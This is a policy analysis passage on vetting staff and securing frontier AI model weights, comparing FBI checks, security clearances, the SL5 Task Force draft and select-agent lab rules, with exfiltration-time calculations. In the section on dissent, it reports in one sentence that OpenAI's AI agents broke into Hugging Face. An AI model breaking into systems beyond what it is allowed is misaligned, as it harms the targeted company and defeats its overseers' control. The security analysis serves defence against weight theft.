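After granting a clearance, the government enrols the person in continuous vetting. Automated checks cover terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records and matters specific to the agency. Clearance holders must complete an updated questionnaire every five years. They must also report certain changes in their own lives and worrying behaviour by others.

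| | FBI security risk assessment | Security clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the person fall into a prohibited category? | Can the government trust the person with classified information? |
| Evidence | Short form, fingerprints and electronic records | Long questionnaire, records, credit checks and, for many clearances, interviews |
| Who decides | CDC or APHIS, after the FBI reports its result | An adjudicator at the sponsoring agency |
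| Non-citizens | Eligible if lawfully present, unless they are nationals of a state sponsor of terrorism without permanent residence | Ineligible, apart from rare grants of limited access |
| Renewal | At least every three years, with alerts in between | Updated questionnaire every five years, with automated checks in between |
| Appeal | In writing within 180 days, then court | Procedure and deadlines vary by agency |

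A developer that wanted clearances for its engineers would first have trouble finding an agency to sponsor them. An agency can sponsor people only for jobs that require access to classified information, and a private company's weights normally aren't classified. A classified contract could justify clearances for the staff who work on it, but not for every engineer who can copy the weights. To cover the others, Congress would have to authorise the same kind of investigation for people who handle designated weights, without giving them access to classified information.

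The citizenship rule is a bigger obstacle. A clearance requirement from Congress for access to weights would exclude Canadians and green card holders, making it stricter than the nationality bars some officials have considered. Lisa Thiergart helps lead the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit working on how developers could reach RAND's highest security level. In a conference talk, *Security* (2025), she argued that clearances were too slow for the industry and that developers couldn't replace all their non-citizen technical staff. She described her staffing figures as informal, but developers clearly recruit heavily from abroad.

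### What each check would find

Suppose an engineer leaves a ten-year-old fraud conviction off the form. Both checks should find a conviction by an American court, because fingerprints lead to the record even if it is under a different name. The FBI would report the engineer as a restricted person if the crime was punishable by more than a year in prison. A clearance adjudicator might have excused the fraud but would treat the omission as a serious breach of trust.

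A conviction in Brazil would be harder to find than an American one. It counts under the select agent rules, but the only foreign police records on the FBI's list of records to check are Canadian. A clearance investigator has a somewhat better chance of finding the conviction because a former colleague might mention it. For American convictions, the records check does nearly as well as a full investigation and costs far less.

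The records check is much worse at detecting debt. An engineer who owes $200,000 and has stopped paying could pass it every three years without the FBI learning of the debt. A clearance investigator would see the debt in a credit check and could ask about it. The adjudicator would probably worry less about medical bills that an applicant is paying off than about gambling losses hidden from a spouse, because a foreign intelligence officer could threaten to reveal the gambling.

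An engineer whose sister works for a foreign government would also pass the FBI check, unless some agency already had information about the family. The sister's job isn't a disqualifier, and the form doesn't cover relatives. The clearance questionnaire does, and an interviewer can find out whether the sister teaches at a public school or works for the security ministry. That distinction matters because millions of people have relatives on a government payroll. But an investigator in California may not be able to confirm what someone does in Beijing, so the result still depends partly on whether the engineer tells the truth.

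Finally, suppose a foreign intelligence officer approaches an engineer at a conference in Singapore two years after the engineer passed vetting. The FBI's alerts wouldn't reveal the meeting, because nobody arrested the engineer. The FBI might learn of it only if American intelligence was already watching the officer. Under clearance rules, the engineer would have to report a suspicious approach, and continuous vetting might detect the trip or unexplained money. An honest engineer would probably report the approach, but a willing recruit wouldn't, and might hide the payment in an account abroad.

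Even continuous vetting can miss people who act after they leave. Intelligence Community News' *Closing Insider Threat Gaps* describes Schmidt, a former Army intelligence sergeant who passed his clearance screening, left the Army in 2020 and then approached Chinese officials. He pleaded guilty in 2025 to attempting to deliver military secrets. The article uses the case to argue for continuous vetting, but he reportedly made contact after he left, so monitoring only serving staff would probably not have caught him. The Army would have had a better chance of stopping him if it had recovered his secure-access device and classified briefings when he left.

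### Options between the two

#### Screening for substantive contacts

According to Just Security, the arms-export rules let an organisation either rely on a clearance from a foreign employee's host government or do its own screening of the employee for substantive contacts. The screening addresses the risk of foreign pressure much more directly than a criminal records search does, and it doesn't require American citizenship.

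The weakness is that the employer does the screening. It can ask about travel and family, but it can't search border records or intelligence files to check the answers. A recruited employee would leave out the contacts that matter. The screening would work much better if the government checked the answers against its own records, because the employee would then have to worry about being caught in a false answer.

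#### Technology control plans

The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a technology control plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Officials can also require a plan as a condition of an export licence. Defence contractors and chipmakers have used these plans for decades to employ foreign staff while keeping some of them away from particular work.

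Just Security suggests that AI developers log what employees type into internal models and what the models produce, because a model can generate controlled information that was never in a file. A developer might also keep some employees off tests designed to produce weapons-related answers without barring them from the model altogether.

A plan like this limits the damage an untrustworthy employee can do, but it doesn't identify who is untrustworthy, so the company should use it alongside vetting. A plan for weights should also cover Americans.

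#### The SL5 Task Force's private clearance

The most detailed private scheme comes from the SL5 Task Force, which included security staff from frontier developers in its work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft designed to stop operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It has developers give every job one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access at level 1 to custody of the weights at level 5.

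Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the government's questionnaire. The company checks the answers against sources a private employer can lawfully use. At levels 4 and 5, it also interviews the employee and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5, much more often than the FBI renews its check.

The duties also increase with the level. Level 3 employees must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Level 4 employees must also give notice of travel, and level 5 adds restrictions that continue after the employee leaves. Only level 5 staff may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people must always be present. The two-person rule is probably the most valuable part of the scheme, because it still helps when vetting has failed, unless the two are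 working together.

A company can learn a lot about an employee's finances and behaviour, but it can't search classified FBI files or follow up a foreign intelligence report. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting is "inherently limited" and that developers may need the government's help. They also leave open how to screen non-citizens and overseas staff to an equivalent standard. Another version of the rule, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, describes two options for the top levels. One is the company-run system, and the other is a formal government partnership, which would give the strongest assurance but might need new legal authority.

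An FBI records check and a company's own screening would together provide much of what a clearance investigation does, without requiring citizenship. The FBI can search records that the company can't see, and the company can collect the financial and personal information that the FBI check leaves out.

The draft goes too far in requiring a level 1 employee with no access to weights to complete a long disclosure form. The answers would help a foreign intelligence service find people to blackmail, and collecting less from most staff would limit what could be stolen. In 2015 the federal government disclosed that hackers had stolen its background-investigation records on 21.5 million people.

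### If the company receives only a recommendation

Under Just Security's proposal, the government would keep counterintelligence information to itself and send the developer only a recommendation about each employee's access. This would protect the government's sources and avoid the conflict with state disclosure rules.

Information would flow much as it does in the select agent program, except that a developer shouldn't read employees' answers to a longer questionnaire. A laboratory's Responsible Official reads a scientist's form before the FBI receives it, but employees would probably be more candid about debts or an affair if only government investigators saw their answers.

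But a laboratory receives a binding decision, while a developer would receive only a recommendation. The developer could ignore it, and would be tempted to if the person were one of its best engineers and officials wouldn't explain their concern. The proposal also doesn't say which agency would make the recommendation or whether the employee could challenge it, as a scientist who is refused access can.

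Secrecy could also make officials too cautious. An official who approves a spy may face an inquiry, while one who wrongly advises against an honest researcher will rarely face consequences. The company couldn't object effectively, because it wouldn't know whether officials had intercepted a message from the researcher's handler or merely failed to confirm a university degree.

A good compromise would be for the government to give the company one of four standard answers: no concern found, limit access, refuse access, or unable to verify. The company would then know whether officials had found a problem or just couldn't finish checking, without the government revealing its sources. A refusal should be binding if the job would let the person copy the weights, and the issuing agency should have to defend it on appeal. For less sensitive jobs, the company could treat the answer as advice.

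### Matching the vetting to the role

The federal government bases the level of vetting for a job on how much damage someone in it could do, according to the *PV Basics Fact Sheet*. Developers could do the same for each kind of access their staff hold.

| Role | Level of vetting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support worker who uses only the released model | Ordinary hiring checks | Customers have the same access |
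| Tester who queries an unreleased model with fewer safeguards | FBI records check, plus contacts screening for work on weapons or cyberattacks | The tester could misuse the model but not take it |
| Engineer whose code runs beside the weights, behind tested limits on copying | FBI records check and contacts screening | A flaw in those limits could expose the weights |
| Researcher or engineer who could copy the weights | Clearance-style investigation | One person could cause a loss that nobody can reverse |
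| Administrator who controls permissions, approves copies or can disable safeguards | Clearance-style investigation, plus a second person's approval for sensitive actions | The administrator could give access to others or make the model dangerous for everyone who uses it |
| Head of security | Actual security clearance | This person needs to receive classified warnings |

Of the people on the list, only the head of security should need an ordinary clearance, because the job would involve classified information. In a serious case, the government could explain its concern to the head of security without telling the rest of the company. The clearance would require American citizenship, but this would restrict one job, or perhaps two with a deputy, instead of hundreds.

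People who could copy weights, approve a copy or disable safeguards should undergo a clearance-style investigation that includes a questionnaire, a credit check, interviews and continuous vetting, but does not require citizenship. Government investigators should conduct it because they can compare the answers with intelligence and border records. The adjudicator could use SEAD 4's guidelines on foreign ties, finances, conduct and handling of information, and leave alcohol, drugs and mental health to the company's suitability assessment.

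These investigations take longer than a records check, so the company would need a way to let new staff start work. A new engineer could begin after passing the FBI check, using an interface that prevents copying, and receive broader access when the investigation ends. The SL5 draft likewise requires extra safeguards for anyone who has access while still being vetted.

The hardest cases will be people with pasts that investigators can't check. A researcher who spent her first 30 years in Iran may have nothing to hide, but American officials can't interview her old neighbours or trust the records the Iranian government supplies. If she has lived in the United States for ten years, they can at least examine that period thoroughly. If she arrived last month, the company should keep her on the interface that prevents copying and ask for a new assessment once she has lived in the country long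 enough for investigators to learn about her.

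## Assessing suitability and reporting concerns inside the company

Government checks may miss that a foreign intelligence officer has recruited an engineer, but a colleague could notice that the engineer has started asking for files his work doesn't require. The suitability rules for Tier 1 agents are meant to make use of such observations.

### What a laboratory checks before access

The regulations let each laboratory decide what the assessment covers, but the Federal Select Agent Program recommends reviewing past addresses, jobs, education, criminal record, professional licences and visa status. Credit checks and drug tests are optional. For future supervisors, the program also suggests looking at past grievances, exit interviews with their staff and how many subordinates have left.

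The laboratory should ask former colleagues about the applicant's honesty, judgement, conflicting loyalties and vulnerability to coercion, and whether they would hire the applicant again. It may also interview the applicant.

The laboratory then weighs all the information together, much as a clearance adjudicator does. A scientist with an old shoplifting conviction gets some credit for honesty by volunteering it, but hiding it raises a new concern. Before weighing a conviction, laboratories should confirm it in court files, because commercial record searches contain errors.

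The Federal Select Agent Program describes three roles in the process:

- The Certifying Official confirms that the person meets the laboratory's requirements. Ideally this is someone outside the person's chain of command, such as a human resources specialist.
- The Reviewer monitors the assessment program and gives a second opinion on difficult cases.
- The Responsible Official makes the final decision on access.

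A laboratory without enough staff can let the Responsible Official also act as the Reviewer, but this removes the second opinion.

The regulations don't require laboratories to offer an appeal against their decisions. The program suggests that they offer one, with an independent review by staff from departments such as security, human resources and legal. A scientist whom CDC refuses can go to court, but one whose own employer finds them unsuitable may have no appeal. An AI statute should require companies to offer an appeal, because losing access to weights could end an engineer's career at the company.

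### What happens during access

Everyone with Tier 1 access must report their own problems and those of colleagues. The Federal Select Agent Program's examples include a marked decline in someone's work, threats, false statements on official forms, laboratory work that doesn't match the official project, and attempts to get access for friends. The program says the yearly briefing on insider threats is for everyone with federal approval at a Tier 1 laboratory, including people who work only with ordinary agents.

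If a report raises a security concern, the laboratory can suspend access while it investigates. It must remove access immediately if it discovers that someone is a restricted person. Someone who loses access to Tier 1 agents may keep access to ordinary ones.

People can also give up access temporarily, such as during a long illness. The Federal Select Agent Program encourages laboratories to allow this and doesn't require them to report it. An AI company should do the same. If engineers often give up access for ordinary reasons, colleagues are less likely to assume that someone who has lost it is under suspicion.

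### Why the duty belongs to the laboratory

In 2009 federal advisers considered whether everyone with access to select agents should join a national personnel reliability program. The military's programs for people who work with nuclear weapons include medical reviews, drug tests and continuous monitoring. The FBI had recently attributed the anthrax letters to a scientist with authorised access, which strengthened the case for a similar program for select agents.

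The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the federal government, recommended against a national program in May 2009. It did not find enough evidence that these programs stop insider threats to justify the burden on laboratories, and it worried that they might harm research. The board preferred to strengthen each institution's culture of responsibility.

The 2010 expert panel took a middle position, supporting assessment before access and monitoring afterwards, but only for the most dangerous agents and with the institution in charge. The 2012 rules largely followed this approach. In 2014 university representatives met FBI officials to discuss how to implement the revised rules. The program now advises laboratories to ask lawyers, police or the FBI's local weapons of mass destruction coordinator how to obtain criminal records lawfully.

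The employer is best placed to assess suitability because it sees people every day and can change their duties within minutes. But it has a conflict of interest, since a laboratory may depend on a scientist's grants and an AI company may depend on one engineer to finish a model on time. The board's doubt about the evidence also applies to AI companies, which shouldn't expect an interview to reveal a future spy. A more realistic benefit is that a colleague who notices a problem knows where to report it.

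### A procedure for an AI company

A developer could start with the program's list of reportable behaviours but should shorten it. The list includes unauthorised work during off-hours, which is a useful warning sign in a laboratory but much less so among engineers who often work at night. It also includes unjustified anger and growing withdrawal, which may indicate a problem at home or just disagreement with management. Unless someone has made a threat, the person reporting a concern should describe a specific action and say when it happened.

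| What someone reports | First step | When to tell the FBI |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained transfer of a large part of the weights | Suspend copying permissions for everyone involved and preserve the logs | Immediately |
| Suspicious approach by a foreign contact, reported by the employee who received it | Interview and support the employee, whose access continues | The same day |
| Hidden payments from a foreign organisation | Suspend copying permissions during the review | Once the company has ruled out a simple error, within three days at most |
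| Use of a colleague's login, or repeated requests for access without a work reason | Suspend the permission involved | If the review finds no innocent explanation |
| Threats against colleagues or systems | Suspend access and protect the people at risk | Immediately if the threat may be criminal |
| Signs of illness or distress, without a threat | Offer help and the option to give up access for a while | Never on this basis alone |
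| Criticism of the company's safety decisions | None; this isn't a security report | Never on this basis alone |

The head of security could act as the Responsible Official. The Reviewer should come from outside the team of the person being assessed and shouldn't report to the head of security, because otherwise the same department would accuse, investigate and decide. Frontier developers have enough staff to keep the roles separate, so they shouldn't have the exemption for short-staffed laboratories.

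A suspension should cover only the permissions that create the risk. If an engineer might copy weights, the company can move the engineer to an interface that prevents copying and leave their salary, job title and other work unchanged. In the notice, the company should say that it is reviewing a report and has reached no conclusion. The suspension should end after ten working days unless the Reviewer renews it in writing. Otherwise a company could leave someone suspended for months to avoid making a decision.

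Outside evaluators who need access to the weights could reuse an existing suitability assessment as well as the government's approval. The select agent program lets a laboratory hosting a visiting trainee rely on checks by the trainee's own institution. The laboratory can refuse access if it can't confirm those checks.

### One report from start to finish

Suppose an engineer called Mark works on making models run faster. A colleague reports that Mark has asked twice for permission to copy a designated model to a storage system his project doesn't use. The colleague adds that Mark recently gave a paid talk for a foreign company and signed a petition to slow down AI development.

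The petition is lawful political activity, so the head of security puts that part of the report in a sealed file, where it can still serve as evidence if Mark later claims retaliation. According to the logs, nobody approved his requests and no weights were moved, so the company has no theft to report. The company suspends his permission to copy weights and tells him why.

On Tuesday the Reviewer interviews Mark, who explains that a teammate asked him to test the new storage system. He shows the message, and the teammate confirms it. Mark also admits that he forgot to declare an $8,000 fee for the talk. The company can't find out who owns the business that paid him, so on Wednesday it sends the business's name to the FBI, explains the concern and notes that the logs show no copying.

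The following Tuesday, the FBI reports no concern. The Reviewer recommends restoring Mark's access, and the Certifying Official confirms that he has corrected his disclosure form. The head of security restores Mark's permissions on Wednesday, the eighth working day. The colleague is told only that the company has dealt with the report.

If Mark had denied receiving the fee when the Reviewer asked about it, or the teammate had never sent the message, the company would have good reason to extend the suspension and give the FBI the whole file. If it decided to remove his access permanently, it would have to give him written reasons and let him appeal to a panel with at least one member from outside the company.

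### Legal limits on what the company can do

A company's assessment would also have to comply with employment and privacy law, though an AI statute could change some of the limits.

#### Background reports in California

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act covers background reports that an employer buys from an outside firm. The employer must give notice and get consent for routine screening, but not when it suspects someone of misconduct. A company could therefore hire an investigator to look into an engineer it suspects without asking the engineer first, but it couldn't secretly order reports on all its engineers every year.

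The Act also generally keeps convictions more than seven years old out of these reports. It makes an exception when a government regulator explicitly requires the employer to check for them, so a federal vetting rule could give companies access to older convictions without overriding the Act. A separate California law largely prevents employers from considering arrests that didn't lead to a conviction. This conflicts with the federal program's suggestion that repeated arrests may reveal a troubling pattern.

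#### Citizenship and national origin

The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from hiring or firing people based on citizenship status. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents. It doesn't protect people on work visas in the same way, but Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protects them from discrimination based on national origin. A company that decided on its own to keep everyone born in China away from its weights would probably break the law, even if it was honestly worried about espionage.

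Both laws have exceptions that a vetting statute could use. The immigration law permits citizenship requirements that come from a law, regulation, executive order or government contract. Title VII permits an employer to turn away someone who hasn't met a national security requirement for the job under a statute or executive order. A purely voluntary agreement with the government might not qualify for either exception. A vetting statute would protect a company that followed a government refusal, but it shouldn't protect one that added its own nationality test.

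#### Health and drug use

HIPAA, the federal health privacy rule, covers health plans, medical providers and the companies that process their data. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, a provider generally needs written authorisation to give an employer the results of a pre-employment medical examination.

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a company may ask current employees about their health only if the question is related to the job and necessary for the business, and it must keep the answers confidential. A colleague's remark that an engineer seems depressed wouldn't normally justify asking for psychiatric records. If Congress required medical evaluations in defined circumstances, the company could cite that conflicting federal requirement as a defense. But Congress should require them sparingly, to avoid discouraging employees from seeking treatment.

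California also protects most employees who use cannabis outside work, except in some jobs that require a federal background investigation. Unless a federal rule triggered this exception, a developer there would usually have to focus on whether an employee was impaired at work.

### When a security case involves people who dissent

Managers can also use reporting systems against people they find inconvenient. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the July attack in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine the attack independently.

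*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account published by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had sent him disappearing messages on the app Signal. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

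OpenAI says they broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it didn't fire them for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman said the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but this wasn't the only reason for the firings. OpenAI also told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, without giving details. OpenAI had a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, which could be worth a great deal to a competitor. Anthropic is giving METR staff access similar to an employee's, but it too excludes model architectures from what its employees should share with them.

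The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press. All three say OpenAI never explained in writing what information they had mishandled. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the only reason the company gave him was the way he communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety groups. He says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared.

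OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* quotes her account that the company had given her this access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked. She says that when she opened a sensitive email by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the access itself wasn't the problem.

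The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI's different reasons don't prove that it invented them, since three people can break different rules, and an employer may have legal reasons not to publish details. But OpenAI's denial isn't strong evidence either because, as Understanding AI points out, a company that had retaliated against its staff would have every reason to hide it.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. If engineers believe Wang's account that she admitted a mistake within minutes and lost her job anyway, the next person who sends a file to the wrong address may not report it.

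Similar disputes have arisen before. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a report that OpenAI fired two safety researchers in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that a former xAI engineer sued the company in June 2026, claiming it had illegally fired him after he raised safety concerns.

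The OpenAI dispute is about model designs and email, and neither side has alleged that anyone stole weights. But a vetting law would make a case like this more serious. If a company had to tell the government why it ended someone's access, as laboratories must, an unfair accusation could count against that person at the next developer.

### Keeping security reports apart from safety complaints

The Federal Select Agent Program advises laboratories to make peer reporting safe and anonymous and to protect whistleblowers from reprisals, but the regulations contain no such protection. An AI statute should include it, because many people with access to weights will have strong opinions about whether their employer is acting safely.

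Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has protected employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger to federal authorities, the state attorney general or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law doesn't clearly protect conversations with an outside auditor such as METR, even if the company invited the auditor in. A federal statute should protect those conversations while still letting the company forbid staff to share designs or weights.

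Security reports and safety complaints should go to different people. The head of security would handle a report that someone had copied weights, while a board committee would handle a complaint that the company was releasing a dangerous model. If one message contained both, each would receive only the part it handles.

Companies should also publish internal rules on working with outside safety groups, which Korbak has asked for since his dismissal. The rules should name the approved organisations and messaging apps, list the subjects that are off limits and identify who can grant exceptions. Employees then wouldn't have to guess whether using Signal could get them fired, and it would be much easier for a company to prove a deliberate violation.

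An employee could use an anonymous report to get rid of a rival, so an anonymous tip alone should be enough for the company to check its logs, but not to suspend someone. The company should discipline people who knowingly make false accusations, but not those who report an honest suspicion that turns out to be wrong.

If someone under investigation has raised a safety concern in the past year, permanently removing their access should require approval from a reviewer outside the company. A spy could file a safety complaint to get this protection, but it wouldn't help much, because the company could still suspend the spy's copying permissions within minutes and the complaint would affect only who made the final decision. The reviewer should see both the complaint and the security evidence, and ask whether the company had treated other employees the same way for similar conduct.

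The government could look for retaliation across the whole company. Each developer would report how many people had lost access, on what grounds, and how many of them had made a safety complaint in the previous year. If 30 percent of those who lost access had complained, compared with 3 percent of all staff with access, the agency should examine the individual files.

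## Building barriers and setting response times

Vetting and reports from colleagues will miss some thieves, so a laboratory also has to slow an intruder down until someone can intervene. The Tier 1 rules combine physical barriers, alarms and a fast response. The same reasoning applies to model weights, but a thief can transfer a terabyte out of a data centre before the police arrive.

### What a Tier 1 laboratory must build

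A laboratory with Tier 1 agents needs at least three security barriers, each of which must add to the time an intruder takes to reach the agents. Only people with federal approval may pass the last one.

A barrier has to be a physical structure that keeps people out. For example, the Federal Select Agent Program accepts a set of barriers in which card readers control the building door and the door to a restricted room, and a biometric lock secures the freezer. Cameras, lights and alarms don't count, because they can't stop anyone. A card reader doesn't count by itself either, because the barrier is the locked door it controls. A trained employee can also count as a barrier while physically present.

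The laboratory must monitor at least one barrier in all conditions, for example by camera or by checking entry logs. Whenever nobody is in the registered rooms, sensors must be set to trigger an alarm, and someone who can interpret the alarm must be able to call guards or police. The laboratory must also plan for power cuts, for example by using doors that stay locked or posting guards in their place.

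A laboratory can meet the response rule by establishing that guards or police will arrive within 15 minutes, or by building barriers that hold an intruder until they arrive, however long that takes. Under the eCFR, response time runs from when the alarm sounds or someone reports an incident to when responders reach the first barrier. It excludes any time before the alarm and the time responders need to get from the first barrier to the intruder.

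CDC originally proposed a flat 15-minute limit. It based the figure on Defense Department and Homeland Security standards for high-value assets, and on response plans that laboratories had submitted since 2003, according to the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012). Commenters asked whether a laboratory would face penalties if the local police took longer. CDC then added the second option, which is sensible because a laboratory can strengthen its barriers but can't control how quickly the police arrive.

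The responders may be unarmed guards, though the program prefers police. It warns that police who get many false alarms may not take the next one seriously, and encourages laboratories to explain the possible consequences of a theft to them.

The response time limit is shorter for two livestock viruses, foot-and-mouth and rinderpest. For these, the eCFR's *§ 121.11 Security* requires four barriers, constant camera surveillance and an on-site armed force that responds within five minutes. A rule for weights could likewise set shorter response times for the models whose theft would do the most damage.

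### What the rules require of computers

The information security rules are meant to stop people from using a laboratory's computers or records to reach an agent. A laboratory must isolate the systems that run its locks from outside connections, or admit only authenticated users. The rules on user access, malicious code, updates and backups serve the same purpose. Staff must immediately report a lost computer or drive if the information on it could help someone get to an agent.

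When CDC proposed these duties, commenters feared it would treat people with access to information about select agents as having access to the agents themselves. CDC replied in the Federal Register that it did not intend to regulate experimental data. A laboratory can therefore keep its anthrax results on an ordinary computer, but it has to protect the code to the freezer that holds the anthrax. The Federal Select Agent Program also applies the 15-minute response rule to information that would let someone reach a Tier 1 agent. The program lets each laboratory choose its encryption strength, with no minimum.

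With model weights, the data itself is the dangerous item, so the rules would have to protect the file as well as control access to it.

### Why delay must come after detection

Guards responding to an alarm can prevent a theft only if they arrive before the thief finishes. Other federal security rules state this principle more directly than the pathogen rules do. A nuclear security rule in the eCFR requires barriers that delay intruders long enough for responders to stop them. A chemical security rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires enough time between when an attack is detected and when it succeeds.

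Suppose a thief needs two minutes to force a laboratory's outer door, three for the inner door and four for the freezer. If an alarm sounds when the outer door gives way, police have seven minutes to arrive before the freezer is open. Police who arrive in 12 minutes satisfy the 15-minute option but are five minutes too late. If the only alarm is on the inner door, police have four minutes, because the thief gets through both doors before the alarm sounds.

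So a laboratory can comply with the first option and still respond too late. The program's guidance partly fixes this by advising laboratories to compare the delay from their barriers with the expected response time. A rule for model weights should require that comparison.

Responders who arrive late may still catch a thief carrying a vial out of the building, but they cannot stop a theft of weights once the last of the data has reached another computer.

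### How long a model takes to leave

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second can send them out in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 100 gigabits a second, it takes 80 seconds.

Even if an alarm sounded as soon as the transfer began, guards who took 15 minutes to arrive would be too late at either speed. The developer can respond faster by cutting the connection automatically, or it can slow the transfer down. To make the same file take 30 days, it would have to limit all outbound traffic to about 3.1 megabits (3.1 million bits) a second, slower than most home broadband.

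The table shows how the time changes with the number of bits that store each parameter.

| Version of the model | File size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 100 gigabits a second | At 3.1 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per parameter | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 160 seconds | 60 days |
| 8 bits per parameter | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 80 seconds | 30 days |
| 4 bits per parameter | 0.5 terabytes | 7 minutes | 40 seconds | 15 days |

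These figures assume that the thief can use the whole connection without interruption and that the network adds no overhead. Real transfers would usually take longer, but a developer should plan for the fastest one.

To choose a cap, the developer can divide the size of the smallest useful copy by the time it needs to detect and stop a theft. If detection takes up to 24 hours and cutting the connection takes another hour, the one-terabyte model needs a cap below about 89 megabits a second. With the stricter cap of 3.1 megabits a second, a thief would have 3.5 percent of the file after 25 hours.

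Several things can make this calculation too optimistic:

- **Compression:** A thief who can run a program beside the weights could shrink them before sending them. The developer should calculate the cap for the smallest version that keeps the dangerous capability, even if it never made that version itself.
- **Partial copies:** If 80 percent of the weights were enough to rebuild a working model, 30 days would become 24. A thief who already had an earlier version might need only the changes.
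- **Several exits:** Ten connections with the same cap let the file out in three days if the thief takes a different tenth through each. The cap has to cover their combined traffic, including traffic from other sites that hold the model.
- **Removable drives:** A fast portable drive can copy a terabyte in about 17 minutes, and a thief can carry it out in a pocket. A network cap does nothing about this.

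A cap also can't protect weights indefinitely, since it only delays a theft that nobody notices. The developer therefore needs to keep a running total of unexplained outbound traffic, because an alarm triggered only by sudden bursts would miss someone who takes 1 percent a day.

A cap also does not stop someone from using the answers that customers legitimately receive to distill the model. The developer has to look for signs of distillation in its customers' queries.

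### Whether a developer could work under a cap

Text uses little bandwidth, so a developer could do a lot of work at 3.1 megabits a second. If a token takes about four bytes and each user receives 50 tokens a second, the connection could carry roughly 1,900 answers at once. That might be enough for an internal research team, but not for a popular commercial service.

A site that serves 100,000 people at once would need about 160 megabits a second on the same assumptions. An attacker could then copy out the one-terabyte model in 14 hours. This is much worse than 30 days but still gives the developer far longer to react than 13 minutes. Serving images and video would need more bandwidth, which would shorten the time further.

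Some specialists RAND interviewed thought output limits could prevent theft without much effect on legitimate use, while others thought the limits would be ineffective and seriously disruptive. Both could be right about different systems, since a cap is much easier to justify for a model that only researchers use than for one that generates video for millions of customers.

The SL5 Task Force's March 2026 draft would cap the data leaving every "weight enclave", a sealed-off part of the network for systems that need direct access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. To save bandwidth, they suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its responses or combining results before sending them out.

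The draft's cap would cause the most trouble for training runs that span several data centres, because those sites exchange huge amounts of data. Any data above the cap would have to travel on encrypted drives. The draft speculates that some kinds of training could be synchronised this way once a day, but says that training across distant sites may prove infeasible. A developer planning to spread its next run over three states would need to know about this rule before building the data centres.

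### What physical barriers still protect

Weights are always stored on some physical machine, so guards and locked doors are still useful. The table shows what they can and can't prevent.

| Item | What a secure room can prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Storage drives | Someone removing or swapping a drive | Remote copying of the file |
| Servers and AI chips | Someone attaching a device to read the weights during use | Malicious code already running on the machine |
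| Administrators' consoles | An outsider sitting down at an open session | An approved administrator abusing the session |
| Devices that store encryption keys | Someone stealing or tampering with the device | A false request that appears valid |
| Equipment that limits outbound traffic | Someone bypassing the limit with a new cable | A slow theft that stays below the limit |

The chips need particular protection because they normally have to decrypt the weights to compute with them. Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of commercial AI chips don't design their security features to withstand physical attack. Until that changes, the security of the room has to make up for this weakness.

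A developer should also search people and equipment on the way out. The Tier 1 rules mainly control who gets in, but an approved technician who copies model weights to a portable drive has already passed every barrier.

### Digital counterparts to the three barriers

Five controls could together do for a network what doors, locks and responders do for a laboratory.

| Control | What it does | Closest laboratory measure | How it can fail |
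|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | Removes direct routes from the internet | Separation from public areas | Someone brings in malicious code on a drive or in an update |
| Cap on outbound traffic | Slows a transfer | A door that takes time to force | Nobody notices a slow theft |
| Encryption with keys held in hardware | Makes a stolen file unreadable | A locked freezer | An attacker reads the weights after the chip decrypts them |
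| Two-person approval | Stops one person from releasing a copy | An optional two-person rule for work after hours | The two collude, or one deceives the other |
| Automatic cut-off | Ends a transfer in progress | Guards or police | It misses the theft, or staff disable it after false alarms |

These controls count as separate barriers only if they fail independently. If one administrator can raise the traffic cap, release the encryption key and approve a copy, a thief who steals that administrator's login gets past all three. The Tier 1 rules don't explicitly require independence, although one of the program's examples uses a different key card for the final room.

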